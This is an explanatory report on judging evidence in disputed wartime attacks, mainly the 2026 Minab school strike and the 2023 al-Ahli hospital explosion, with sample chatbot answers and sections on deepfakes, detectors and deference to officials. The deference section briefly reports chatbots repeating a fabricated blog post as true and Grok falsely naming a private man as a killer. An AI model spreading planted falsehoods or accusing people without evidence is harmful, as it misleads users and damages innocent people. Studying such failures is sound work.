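Satellite images from Planet Labs came next. According to a New York Times analysis described in FactCheck.org's *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran*, they showed precision strikes on the school and at least six buildings of the Revolutionary Guard base beside it. Older images showed that the school building had been part of the base in 2013, but that a barrier separated the two by 2016.

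On March 4, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first American strikes had focused on southern Iran, where Minab is, while Israel had mostly hit air defenses in the north. The next day, two unnamed US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were likely responsible, but the officials did not rule out that new evidence could clear the United States. An Israeli military official told The Wall Street Journal that Israel was looking into the incident but knew of no Israeli strike in the area.

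The images made a stray Iranian missile unlikely, since one misfire can't damage seven buildings precisely. Some opponents of the Iranian government were promoting that theory with a photograph from Zanjan, in northwestern Iran, rather than Minab. The images could not show whether the strike was American or Israeli, but Caine's account, which placed American forces near the school, pointed to an American one. His account was also stronger evidence than most official statements, because he was describing the campaign in general and had no obvious reason to place American forces there falsely.

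The weapon was still unidentified. The building's military past suggested that someone had used an old target list, but that was only a plausible guess about intent.

> The United States probably hit the school. Satellite images show precise strikes on it and on the base next door, the top US general says American forces were bombing southern Iran, and officials have told Reuters that military investigators suspect a US strike. The investigation isn't finished, and the weapon and the reason remain unknown.

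### Trump blames Iran

On March 7, a reporter asked Trump whether the United States had bombed the school. He said no. In his opinion, the strike "was done by Iran", whose munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing near him, said only that the government was investigating and that Iran was the only side that targeted civilians.

Trump's explanation was specific enough to check, and it did not fit the satellite images. An inaccurate weapon might hit a school by accident, but several such weapons would be very unlikely to also hit the buildings of a neighboring military base. He offered no images, debris or radar data to support his explanation. An AI system should have reported his statement as news, but barely changed its estimate of who was responsible.

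> President Trump said today that Iran hit the school because its weapons are inaccurate. He gave no evidence, and satellite images show precise hits on several buildings, which doesn't fit a stray missile. The United States is still the most likely attacker.

### The Mehr video

The following day, Iran's semi-official Mehr agency posted a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building in the compound. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero report that Bellingcat researchers compared trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images and established that the camera was pointed toward the school. The researchers also used shadows to check whether the time of day matched the strikes, and looked for signs of AI generation or editing. They found no irregularities.

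Mehr is on one side of the war and chose what to publish, but it had no control over the satellite images that Bellingcat compared with the video. Frankel writes that the Associated Press located the video separately, and Thomas and Sardarizadeh report in *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows* that BBC Verify confirmed it was authentic. All three teams examined the same seven-second video, so their agreement is good evidence that it was genuine, but not three separate pieces of evidence about who hit the school.

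Trevor Ball of Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Eight munitions experts told The Washington Post that its shape resembled a Tomahawk's. OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), an NPR report, quotes the weapons expert Jeffrey Lewis as calling the missile consistent with a Tomahawk, but notes that the video's quality made precise identification difficult.

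The video showed a missile striking a building in the compound, probably a clinic, when smoke was already rising from the area of the school. It established that American forces had bombed the compound on the day of the attack, but it did not show a missile hitting the school. The conclusion that American forces also hit the school is an inference, though a strong one. Otherwise, another force would have had to make a precise strike on the school on the same day that American missiles were destroying the buildings around it.

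> An Iranian agency has posted a video of what looks like a Tomahawk missile hitting a building near the school, and Bellingcat has matched the video to satellite images. The United States is the only party in this war known to have Tomahawks. The video doesn't show the strike on the school itself, but it makes US responsibility very likely.

### The claim about Iranian Tomahawks

Trump responded on March 9 that Iran "also has some Tomahawks" and that many other countries buy them. Mark Cancian, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told FactCheck.org that Iran has none. He said the only countries besides the United States that use them are Britain, Australia, Japan and the Netherlands, none of which was fighting in the war.

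Trump's new claim also conflicted with his old one. On March 7, he had argued that Iran hit the school because its weapons were inaccurate. Two days later, he suggested that Iran might have used a Tomahawk, one of the world's more accurate missiles. When PolitiFact asked the White House for evidence that Iran was responsible, a spokesperson offered only Trump's remarks about Tomahawks. At the same press conference where he made those remarks, Trump also said "I just don't know enough about it". An AI system should have included that statement, because he largely withdrew his denial by saying he didn't know the facts.

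The same day, The New York Times reported on photographs from Iran's state broadcaster that showed missile fragments near the school. The fragments carried a US Defense Department code. Missile remnants had been one of the last major kinds of evidence still missing, and N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a weapons specialist, had told Reuters that someone would need to examine them to determine responsibility more definitively.

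Photographs fell somewhat short of that. No independent agency had reached the site, and several missiles had hit the compound, so a fragment found near the school could have come from a missile that hit something else. The code was better evidence of what the weapon was than of which missile hit which building.

> The United States very likely hit the school. There is no evidence that Iran has Tomahawks, and the other countries that use them aren't fighting in this war. Photographs of missile fragments near the school show a US Defense Department code, although they come from Iranian state television and no outside investigator has reached the site.

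### The preliminary inquiry

Hegseth told reporters on March 10 that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". A day later, The New York Times (2026) reported that his department's inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible, as open-source investigators had. Officials attributed the strike to human error, and the inquiry suggested that outdated coordinates had led to the mistake.

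A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was less certain about the cause. One person familiar with the strike said the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but didn't know whether American forces had hit the wrong building or mistaken the school for the depot.

At this point an AI should have been more confident that the United States was responsible than that the strike was a mistake. Officials had no evident reason to claim American responsibility falsely, and their account matched the images, the video and the fragments. But once they had conceded responsibility, they had a reason to call the strike a mistake. The building's history made that explanation plausible, but no document was available to confirm it.

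> The United States almost certainly hit the school. The New York Times reports that a preliminary military inquiry reached this conclusion, which fits the satellite images, video and missile fragments. Officials describe the strike as a mistake based on old information, but the government hasn't published the findings or accepted responsibility.

On March 27, Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* filled the gap that the Mehr video had left. It analyzes two more videos, both released by Iran's foreign ministry. One shows missiles striking the area around the school, and the other shows Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two buildings in the base. According to MiGFlug's *Two Waves Over Minab*, a summary on an aviation site, the first video shows about ten Tomahawks landing in about 50 seconds, and the second shows a separate wave.

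The second video suggests that early reports got the timing wrong. If the building in Mehr's clip was the clinic, the missile probably belonged to the later wave. NPR had written that it struck "shortly after" the school was hit, but later reconstructions put about three hours between the waves. The gap affects how people judge the attack. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, argued in July that the first news reports about the school gave American forces a chance to reconsider before they struck again.

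> Newly verified videos show Tomahawk missiles hitting the compound in two waves, and one shows strikes on the area around the school. This is the most direct visual evidence so far that the United States hit the school. I may have told you earlier that the missile in the Mehr video struck just after the school was hit. The gap was probably longer.

### From June to November

Trump still denied responsibility in late June. "I don't think it was us," he said, because there had been "missiles flying all over the place". He also said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes what the Associated Press had learned by then. According to a US official, the military knew almost from the start that it had struck the area, but took time to verify that a school had been hit. An analyst had identified the building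 as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who developed targets didn't know. AP still could not say how many missiles had hit the school.

CNN reported more about the cause in July. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes a source as saying that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. According to Egypt Independent, investigators had submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked for the findings on July 13. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul less than a month after it happened.

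> The United States hit the school, apparently because its target information was out of date. President Trump says he doesn't think so, but he also says he hasn't read the military's report. The Pentagon hasn't released that report, and the number of missiles that hit the school is still unknown.

Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible. Officials described a "cascade of preventable failures", which PressTV quoted in the headline of *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026). PressTV is Iranian state media, but here it was only relaying Bloomberg's report.

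The same month, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack. The mission went further than the leaks on intent, concluding that American forces had meant to hit that building and had been reckless about the risk that it was civilian. This is compatible with a targeting mistake, since someone can aim at a building they wrongly believe is military. The dispute is about how careless the mistake was and whether it was a war crime.

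In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the Pentagon's report until after the November 3 elections, although the investigation had been nearly complete for months. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) adds that the report blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. On November 10, the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to refer a resolution to impeach Hegseth to a committee, according to *Pete Hegseth impeachment proposals* (The Dispute Index, 2026). The resolution cites the Minab strike, but the vote to refer it did not establish what happened. The Pentagon had still not formally accepted responsibility.

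> The United States hit the school. Officials blame outdated information and other failures, while a UN mission says American forces acted recklessly. As of November, the Pentagon hadn't published its report or formally accepted responsibility.

### The death toll

The death toll remained uncertain long after responsibility was clear. Iran was reporting at least 153 deaths by March 2. A week later, OPB gave a range of 165 to 180 from state media, and Thomas and Sardarizadeh reported an official figure of 168. On March 11, The Philadelphia Inquirer gave at least 175. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including 120 students and an unborn child.

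Outsiders could not count the dead directly because Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, many bodies were beyond recognition, and relatives feared punishment if they spoke. There was no public list of names. Airwars spent months identifying victims from open sources and by July had named 157 of the dead (123 children and 34 adults). It put the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials never found the remains of three children, which may explain why Airwars counts three more children than the prosecutor.

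The number 168 had become a symbol by then. Iran's soccer players wore it on pins at the World Cup, and its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168", months after the prosecutor had announced a lower figure. A number can also get distorted as people repeat it. The CNN article in Egypt Independent cites state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, but the 168 was probably an early total that included adults.

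Most early coverage misleadingly called Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school. It taught boys and girls separately, and the prosecutor's final list has 73 boys and 47 girls. Hardly anyone disputed the description, so an AI system that examined only the disputed parts of the story would have missed the problem.

A user who asks today about the death toll should get the range from Airwars and the prosecutor's figure, with the source of each. Uncertainty about the toll shouldn't affect the answer about responsibility, because the evidence that identified the missile doesn't depend on how many people it killed.

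### When "probably" became the right answer

The table tracks the probability that the United States hit the school. The starting estimate and likelihood ratios are invented, but they show roughly how much each piece of evidence should have mattered.

| Date | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | US responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | Starting estimate | none | 50.0% |
| March 4–5 | Satellite images and Caine's account | 6 | 85.7% |
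| March 5 | Officials' comments to Reuters | 3 | 94.7% |
| March 7 | Trump blames Iran | 0.9 | 94.2% |
| March 8 | Mehr's video | 4 | 98.5% |
| March 9 | Photographs of fragments | 1.5 | 99.0% |
| March 11 | Reports on the preliminary inquiry | 2 | 99.5% |

The last ratio is low because the officials who spoke to Reuters on March 5 were describing the same inquiry. Counting that inquiry twice at full strength would repeat the mistake of treating a repost as new evidence. Trump's claim about Iranian Tomahawks isn't in the table because its ratio is about 1.

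An AI could arguably have said before March 5 that the strike was probably American. By the evening of March 4, Caine had said that American forces were in the south and Israeli forces mostly in the north. Someone who also knew that a Revolutionary Guard base stood beside the school had good reason to suspect an American strike on the base. Even on the first day, it was reasonable to say that the United States or Israel probably did it, because that didn't require choosing between the two.

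The case for waiting until March 8 is that nobody had identified a weapon before then. The satellite images showed precise strikes but not who carried them out, Caine had described Israel's targets only as "predominantly" in the north, and the Reuters sources were anonymous and tentative. A false accusation during a war can also do serious harm. Someone who began at 25% and gave the anonymous officials no weight would have reached only 67% on March 5, then 88% after Mehr's video.

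March 5 still seems the best date to start saying "probably". By then, three kinds of evidence pointed to the United States, including one from its own investigators. Even someone who began at 25% would have reached 86% after giving those investigators the weight in the table. The objections to March 5 are better reasons to avoid "almost certainly", which became justified around March 11, because "probably" already leaves room for error.

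A later date is much harder to defend. An AI system that waited for the government to accept responsibility would still have had no answer in November. One that adopted the president's account would have switched to blaming Iran on March 7, two days after American responsibility had become the better-supported answer.

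## When have footage and independent analysis misled?

Footage and outside analysis pointed to the right answer within days in the Minab case, but not after the explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City on October 17, 2023. Newsrooms and intelligence agencies misread a few seconds of genuine video, and nobody has yet proved who caused the explosion.

### The first hours at al-Ahli

At 6:59 pm, something exploded in the hospital's courtyard, where families had taken shelter from Israeli bombing. Gaza's Health Ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike, and The New York Times ran the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2023) describes how the Times first dropped "Israeli" and then replaced "strike" with "blast". According to Nieman Lab (2023), the top headline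 said "blast" by 4:28 pm in New York, about four and a half hours after the explosion.

All these headlines attributed the claim to Palestinians. Six days later the paper's editors decided that attribution had not been enough, because the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and did not make clear that nobody could immediately verify them. A chatbot that opens with an accusation and adds "according to officials" can mislead in the same way.

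A BBC correspondent said on air that it was hard to see what the explosion could be other than an Israeli airstrike, given its size. The BBC later apologized for the speculation. The size of a fireball doesn't reliably show what weapon caused it, because burning fuel can make a small warhead look like a large bomb.

Israel did not deny responsibility at first. Gulf Today's *At least 500 killed in Israeli airstrike on Al Ahli Baptist Hospital* (2023) quotes the military spokesman Daniel Hagari: "We will look into it". An aide to Prime Minister Netanyahu posted that the air force had hit a Hamas base inside the hospital, then deleted the post. Nothing suggests the aide was in a position to know, so the post was weak evidence of Israeli responsibility. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* reports that three and a half hours after the explosion, Hagari blamed a failed rocket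 from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas. The group denied it.

Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the African Union condemned Israel for bombing the hospital. Pompilio and Wittes found that almost none of the governments and international bodies that spoke early had revised their statements by October 23. Even the Red Cross, which blamed no one, cited reports that the hospital "was destroyed", though it was still standing. An AI system that counted these statements as corroboration would mostly have counted the ministry's claim again.

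### A light in the sky

Al Jazeera's live broadcast from Gaza City that evening showed a light that rose, changed direction and burst, seconds before the hospital exploded. NPR's *Here's the available evidence of what happened at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital* (2023) described the light only as "what could be a rocket", but Israel's military shared the clip three times as footage of the misfired rocket, and US intelligence agencies said it showed a Palestinian rocket suffering a "catastrophic motor failure". On October 21, the Associated Press's *Rocket from Gaza appeared to go astray, likely caused deadly hospital explosion* relied heavily on the same clip, and CNN drew a similar conclusion.

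One camera can show the direction of a light but not how far away it is, so a light above the hospital and one several kilometers behind it can look the same. With two cameras in different places, investigators can draw a line from each toward the light and see where the lines cross. Murphy, Polglase and colleagues acknowledge in CNN's corrected analysis, *Forensic analysis of images and videos suggests rocket caused Gaza hospital blast*, that two researchers posting on X did this first. The New York Times' *A Close Look at Some Key Evidence in the Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023) matched the livestream with five other videos and found that the projectile had come from Israel, near the town of Nahal Oz, and had burst at least two miles from the hospital.

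Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation* puts the burst at an altitude of 5 km and a distance of 5.7 km from the hospital, about eight seconds before the explosion there. For an object that simply drops,

**fall time = √(2 × height / gravity) = √(2 × 5,000 / 9.8) ≈ 32 seconds**

Fragments thrown downward would land sooner, so the distance is the stronger argument. A fragment would have to travel at more than 700 meters a second, about twice the speed of sound, to cover 5.7 km in eight seconds.

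CNN and AP withdrew their readings of the clip, but a few people still disagreed about what the light was. Justin Bronk, a military analyst quoted in The Washington Post's *A barrage and a midair explosion* (2023), thought it was a rocket losing control and breaking up. The US intelligence office told The New York Times that it interpreted the video differently. Forensic Architecture and Human Rights Watch think the projectile was an Israeli interceptor, although Israel's military says it fired none at that time.

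### The case for a rocket without the livestream

In *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion*, Biesecker dropped the livestream but kept the conclusion that a rocket from Gaza had probably hit the hospital. That can be reasonable, since a claim can be right even if some of the evidence for it is wrong, but confidence in the claim should fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone began with even odds between a Palestinian rocket and an Israeli weapon, and gave the damage a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of the rocket and the livestream a ratio of 5. The odds in favor of the rocket would have been 30 to 1, or 97%. Without the livestream they are 6 to 1, or 86%. AP's editors wrote that their assessment "has not changed", but readers couldn't tell from this that the conclusion now had less support.

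The damage is the best remaining evidence. Human Rights Watch measured the crater from photographs at about 90 by 60 centimeters and no more than 40 centimeters deep. Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator, told CNN that even the smallest version of a common guided bomb leaves a crater three meters wide. Another specialist would have expected an artillery shell to leave one five meters wide. A video filmed 160 meters from the hospital recorded the sound of a munition with a motor, which neither shells nor ordinary bombs have. In its November 2023 report, Human Rights Watch called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely". It attributed the explosion to an apparent rocket of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, but did not decide who had fired it.

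Palestinian fighters had launched a barrage from southwest of the hospital, toward the northeast, 43 seconds before the explosion. AP counted at least 17 rockets. Human Rights Watch cites research suggesting that 10–20% of rockets from Gaza fail. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 17 failed is between 83% and 98%. A misfire would therefore be unsurprising, but a failed rocket can come down almost anywhere along its path, so this probability is weak evidence of whether one hit the hospital courtyard.

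The missing debris also counts against Hamas's account. Police explosives specialists examined the crater that evening, and a witness told Human Rights Watch that Interior Ministry employees took all the shrapnel. One Hamas official said the remnants would "soon be shown to the world", but another said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Hamas had an obvious motive to show the remnants if they came from an Israeli weapon, yet no fragment had been made public two years later, when Airwars last updated its file. This absence is not proof, because the war may have destroyed whatever the police collected.

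Some of Israel's other evidence is weaker. In the phone call that Israel released, the speakers say the rocket came from a cemetery behind the hospital, but Israel's own map shows a launch site several kilometers away, and CNN could not authenticate the call. The Israeli military also reports, in *The Spokesperson of the Islamic Jihad Political Bureau discloses to Unit 504*, that a captured Islamic Jihad spokesman admitted under interrogation that his group's rocket caused the explosion. A prisoner may tell interrogators what they want to hear, and a political spokesman may not know who fired which rocket, so his admission should change the estimate very little.

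### The case against it

Forensic Architecture's best argument is against Israel's claim that a rocket's unspent propellant caused most of the damage. The group tracked all 17 visible rockets in the barrage frame by frame and found that each burned over 1.8 to 2 km, reached a similar speed and stopped flaring about 4 km west of the hospital. If they had all used up their fuel, none could have produced the fireball in the way Israel described.

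This is a serious problem for Israel's explanation, but it does not rule out a rocket. A rocket that has burned all its fuel can still fall short while carrying its warhead. An explosives specialist told CNN that shrapnel had probably ignited fuel in the parked cars, which could explain the fire. The New York Times also found that fighters had launched rockets from a second position, northwest of the hospital. Forensic Architecture itself calls the cause inconclusive.

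Dark marks fan out from the crater toward the southwest. According to Murphy and colleagues, they could have come from a rocket arriving from the southwest, which scorches the ground as it approaches, or a shell arriving from the northeast, which throws debris forward. Forensic Architecture and two other groups concluded that the projectile came from the northeast. Anyone who uses the marks to work out the direction must first assume something about the weapon, which is also in dispute.

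The injuries are also hard to interpret. Forensic Architecture's *When it stopped being a war* reconstructs the night with Ghassan Abu-Sittah, a surgeon who was working at the hospital. He remembers clean cuts and amputations and believes a fragmentation weapon caused them. A nurse at al-Shifa Hospital, which received many of the wounded, told Human Rights Watch that most had serious burns. Both accounts could be right, because a rocket with a warhead can cause both kinds of injury.

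There were good reasons to suspect Israel before anyone examined the crater. An Israeli illumination shell had hit the same hospital three days earlier, Israel was bombing nearby, and its aircraft were in the area. Specialists consulted by Le Monde thought a small Israeli missile fired from a drone or helicopter could have caused a small explosion. But Human Rights Watch did not find the regular fragment pattern that common missiles of this kind leave.

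Investigators broadly agree on when and where the explosion happened. They also broadly agree that it killed many civilians and that the damage does not fit a large Israeli bomb. They disagree about the weapon, the direction it came from and who fired it. An AI system asked about the cause today could reasonably answer that it was probably a Palestinian rocket, but not that it almost certainly was.

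### How many people died

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Health Ministry, first evening | 300–500, widely reported as at least 500 |
| Health Ministry, next day | 471 |
| Director of al-Shifa Hospital | About 250 |
| US intelligence | 100–300 |
| Airwars | 63–471 |

Airwars' lower figure covers the people it could identify from relatives' posts and other public sources, so the true toll is probably higher. Its upper figure is the ministry's count of 471. Human Rights Watch could not corroborate that count and found it strange that the ministry reported more people killed than injured (342), since explosions usually injure more people than they kill.

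The figure of 500 may have come partly from a translation error. Silent Lunch's *Did the Entire Media Industry Misquote a Hamas Spokesperson?* cites two translators hired for the article, who said that a ministry spokesman had spoken of more than 500 "victims" or "casualties", not deaths. But Gulf Today's article from the same day quotes the ministry as saying that "300 to 500 displaced people" had been killed. Its headline gave the top of that range as a minimum.

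### Copied readings and missing footage

Idrees Ahmad, a journalism lecturer interviewed in Al Jazeera's *Hijacking truth*, argues that open-source researchers fell into groupthink. Anonymous accounts placed the light directly over the hospital, better-known experts endorsed them, and newsrooms quoted the experts. AP had consulted half a dozen experts about the livestream. If they all saw the same misleading angle, their agreement was little stronger evidence than one expert's opinion.

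Ahmad goes too far when he treats the whole rocket theory as a rationalization. The crater was small regardless of what the livestream showed, and Human Rights Watch reached its conclusion even though it rejected the livestream. Its work was not fully independent, however, because it had also read other organizations' analyses. People who didn't believe Israel misread the livestream too. In one of its own investigations, Al Jazeera used the clip to argue that Israel had shot down a Palestinian rocket, when the light was probably the Israeli interceptor.

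Footage can also mislead because it is incomplete. At night, cameras pick up burning rocket motors but not a falling shell or bomb, which gives off no light. Videos that show rockets and no shells are therefore roughly what we would expect even if a shell hit the hospital. Foreign journalists could not enter Gaza, and no published video shows the object that landed. The clip that corrected the livestream came from a camera that happened to be pointing toward Gaza from an Israeli beach town about 60 km away. An AI system should consider what the cameras could have recorded before it treats a lack of footage as evidence.

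### How pictures deceive

The livestream was genuine, and people misled one another only about what it showed. Other genuine footage misleads because someone gives it the wrong time or place. JURIST describes an Israeli post about al-Ahli that included video of rockets launched about an hour after the explosion. Israel later removed the video from the post.

Trimming a video can mislead viewers even if the remaining frames are unaltered. A clip of the Alex Pretti shooting that began with the first shot would leave out the officer taking Pretti's gun a second earlier. Unedited footage can also mislead if someone staged the scene. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, pro-Russian sources published footage of a supposed roadside bombing in Donbas. Bellingcat reported that a skull at the scene had cuts like those made in an autopsy, which suggested that someone had placed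 a corpse there.

People also make synthetic pictures of real events. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, fake pictures of his arrest spread online. An AI system that exposes such a picture should say in the same answer that the arrest did happen. After Pretti's death, an AI-generated image showed him holding a gun. The image was easier to believe because he did have a gun, but the real videos show him holding a phone.

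AI "enhancement" is harder to recognize as fake because the user starts with a real image and may only want to see it more clearly. Software that makes an image four times as wide and four times as tall must produce sixteen pixels for each original one, and it fills them with detail that resembles its training images. If a dark object in someone's hand is only a few pixels wide, the software may draw a convincing phone or a convincing gun, and neither is evidence of what the person held. One enhanced still of the Pretti shooting, which a senator displayed on the Senate floor, showed an agent with no head. A wrongly drawn hand would have been much harder to notice. An AI system should examine the original frame and never use an enhanced copy to identify a face or a weapon.

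### Real footage dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny genuine footage, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In September 2025, President Trump posted a video of a US strike on a boat that he said had left Venezuela carrying drugs. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, suggested that the video was AI-generated, citing an answer from Gemini that this was very likely. He could present that answer as a forensic test, although it was not one. Reuters ran initial checks with a detection tool and found no sign of manipulation. Members of Congress later watched more footage of the same strike.

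Such accusations are older than generative AI. Ahmad gives the example of Muhammad al-Durrah, a boy whom a television crew filmed under fire in Gaza in 2000. More than twenty years later, some people still insist that the footage was staged.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured the effect in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal from text or video, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The dismissal increased support for the politician when the evidence was text, but generally not when it was video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before most people had seen convincing AI-generated video, so video may offer less protection now.

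Like other denials, "this looks AI-generated" is weak evidence unless it comes with something specific to check, such as a shadow that points the wrong way. An AI system should not guess from a video's general appearance whether it is AI-generated.

### What detectors and provenance records can establish

Some companies' image generators add a watermark, a pattern that people can't see but the company's software can detect. WIRED reported that Google's watermark, SynthID, turned up in one of the fake pictures of Maduro's arrest. The watermark is strong evidence that someone made or edited the picture with a Google tool, but it doesn't show how much they changed, because a real photograph may carry the same mark after a minor edit.

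A clean result from a watermark detector is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the fakes in circulation come from a tool that adds a watermark, and that the watermark survives cropping and compression 80% of the time. The detector then finds 40% of fakes and misses 60%. If it never flags real pictures, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and lowers the probability that a picture is fake from 50% to about 38%.

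Other detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in images. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its detector caught about 98% of images from its DALL-E 3 model and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. It flagged only 5–10% of images from other companies' models. Even when a detector has low error rates, many of its alarms can be false if fakes are rare. Among 10,000 pictures, of which 100 came from DALL-E 3 and the rest were real, the detector would flag about 98 fakes and up to 50 real pictures, so as many as a third of its alarms would be false.

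Deepfake detectors are also less accurate outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors scored 45–50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. These figures predate the generators of late 2026, and an error rate measured on one generation of fakes may not hold for the next.

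Under the C2PA provenance standard, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed history to a file, and software can detect whether anyone has altered the file or its history since the last signature. A valid record can show which device or program signed the file and what edits it logged, but not that the scene was real, because a signing camera can photograph a staged event or a screen. Signing can also fail, as in 2025, when Nikon revoked its certificates after a user found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it shouldn't have.

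Most files on social media have no provenance record. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video that carried one. Only YouTube indicated to users that the video was not real, and it did so in the description. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence that a video is fake, and treating it as suspicious would mostly penalize witnesses with ordinary phones.

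None of these tools would have prevented the al-Ahli mistake. A perfect detector would have classified the livestream as authentic, and a perfect provenance record would have confirmed the camera and the time. Only footage from a second camera showed that the light was far from the hospital.

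## When should an AI defer to an authority's account?

An AI system can reasonably defer to an official account when the body giving it measured the fact itself, has no stake in the answer and would have reported a different result if it had found one. A seismological agency's figure for an earthquake's size usually meets these conditions, but an army's account of whom it has just bombed usually doesn't, so a system should treat it as evidence from an interested party.

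### Holding office and knowing the facts

"Authority" can mean the power to make decisions or the kind of knowledge that makes someone worth believing. A defense minister gets the power by appointment, but is worth believing about an airstrike only if they have seen the flight logs and are willing to describe them honestly. The statements about the Minab school strike show how little rank may matter to whether an account is credible.

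| Speaker | Position to know | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, March 7 | Could have asked for a briefing, but said two days later that he didn't know enough | Strong interest in denying US responsibility |
| General Caine, March 4 | Good on where US forces were operating | Little, since he was describing the campaign in general |
| Unnamed US officials, March 5 | Fairly good, since they knew what military investigators thought | What they said hurt their own side |
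| Minab's prosecutor, April | Good on the number of dead, poor on the weapon | Iran gained from a high toll, but the prosecutor announced one lower than the earlier official figure |

The highest-ranking official gave the least useful account. An AI system has to judge each claim separately, asking whether the speaker has access to the relevant facts and a stake in the matter, because a prosecutor who can count bodies has no access to American target lists.

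### The case for deference

Those who favor deferring argue that officials have access to evidence nobody else sees, while an AI system often can't verify what happened. They add that users and propagandists can manipulate the system and that its errors can reach millions of people. They conclude that a system does the least harm by repeating the official account until a court, an inquiry or the officials themselves correct it.

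Officials often have better access to the facts, especially about their own operations, but those are also the facts they have most reason to hide. An air force knows which bombs it dropped, and it will take the blame if one of them hit a school. An AI that judged sources by access alone would therefore trust armies most on the questions where they are most tempted to mislead.

An AI system's inability to verify events is a real limit, but it applies to the official account as much as to the accusation. If the system can check neither, it should say so. It can also report a check that a competent investigator has published. The argument for deferring because of this limit is most persuasive when no such check exists, because Full Fact found that chatbots often misread unverified pictures. Even then, the system can report what officials say without asserting that it is true.

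Good evidence supports the premise about manipulation. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a BBC journalist who published a blog post of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews then repeated as true. Lawfare warns that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, often to get false claims into AI models. A false claim in a chatbot's answer is also harder to trace than one on social media, because there is no public post to flag.

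Deferring to officials would have protected the chatbots from the fake blog, but it would not protect them from a government, which can publish a falsehood under its own name. A better defense is for a chatbot to change its answer only when given material that others can examine, not because a user insists or a publisher labels its own web page verified.

The last premise, that a chatbot's errors can reach millions, applies equally when the chatbot repeats an official error. But it does support extra caution before accusing a private person. An army can answer a false accusation at a press conference, but Michael Mallinson, the retired banker whom Grok falsely named as Charlie Kirk's killer, had no such platform. A system should therefore require more evidence to accuse a private individual than to doubt a ministry's account.

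Deference is easier to defend when the user is deciding what to do. Suppose an army says a neighborhood contains a military target and orders residents to evacuate, and the order has only a 10% chance of being necessary. Leaving for a night is a small burden compared with a 10% risk of death, so an AI system should tell the user to leave. It can do that without endorsing the army's claim about the target.

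### The case against deference

Critics of deference point to conflicts of interest, to states that lie and to the loss of a check on power.

When an authority has a conflict of interest, an AI should weigh its account carefully but not reject it for that reason alone. The same applies to accusers, who have interests too. Iran, for example, wanted the world to blame the United States for the strike on the school in Minab, and the United States had in fact carried it out.

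Some states maintain a lie for decades. The Soviet Union blamed Nazi Germany for the 1940 Katyn massacre of Polish prisoners and did not admit its own responsibility until 1990. A system that waited for an official correction would have repeated the lie until then. Deferring only to honest governments does not solve the problem, because someone has to decide which governments are honest by comparing their past statements with the evidence, and deference was supposed to make that unnecessary.

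One argument against deferring to officials is that those who lie need other people to repeat the lie, or at least not to challenge it. Anthropic raises a related worry in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which is that AI systems could remove a check on illegitimate seizures of power by replacing the many people whose cooperation such seizures have historically needed. A chatbot that gave millions of people the government's account as fact would weaken the check that journalists provide.

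This is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate because most people still get their news elsewhere. AI companies are also awkward watchdogs, since no one elected them and several sell their models to governments. That is a reason for a chatbot to show users the evidence, so that they don't have to trust either the company or the ministry.

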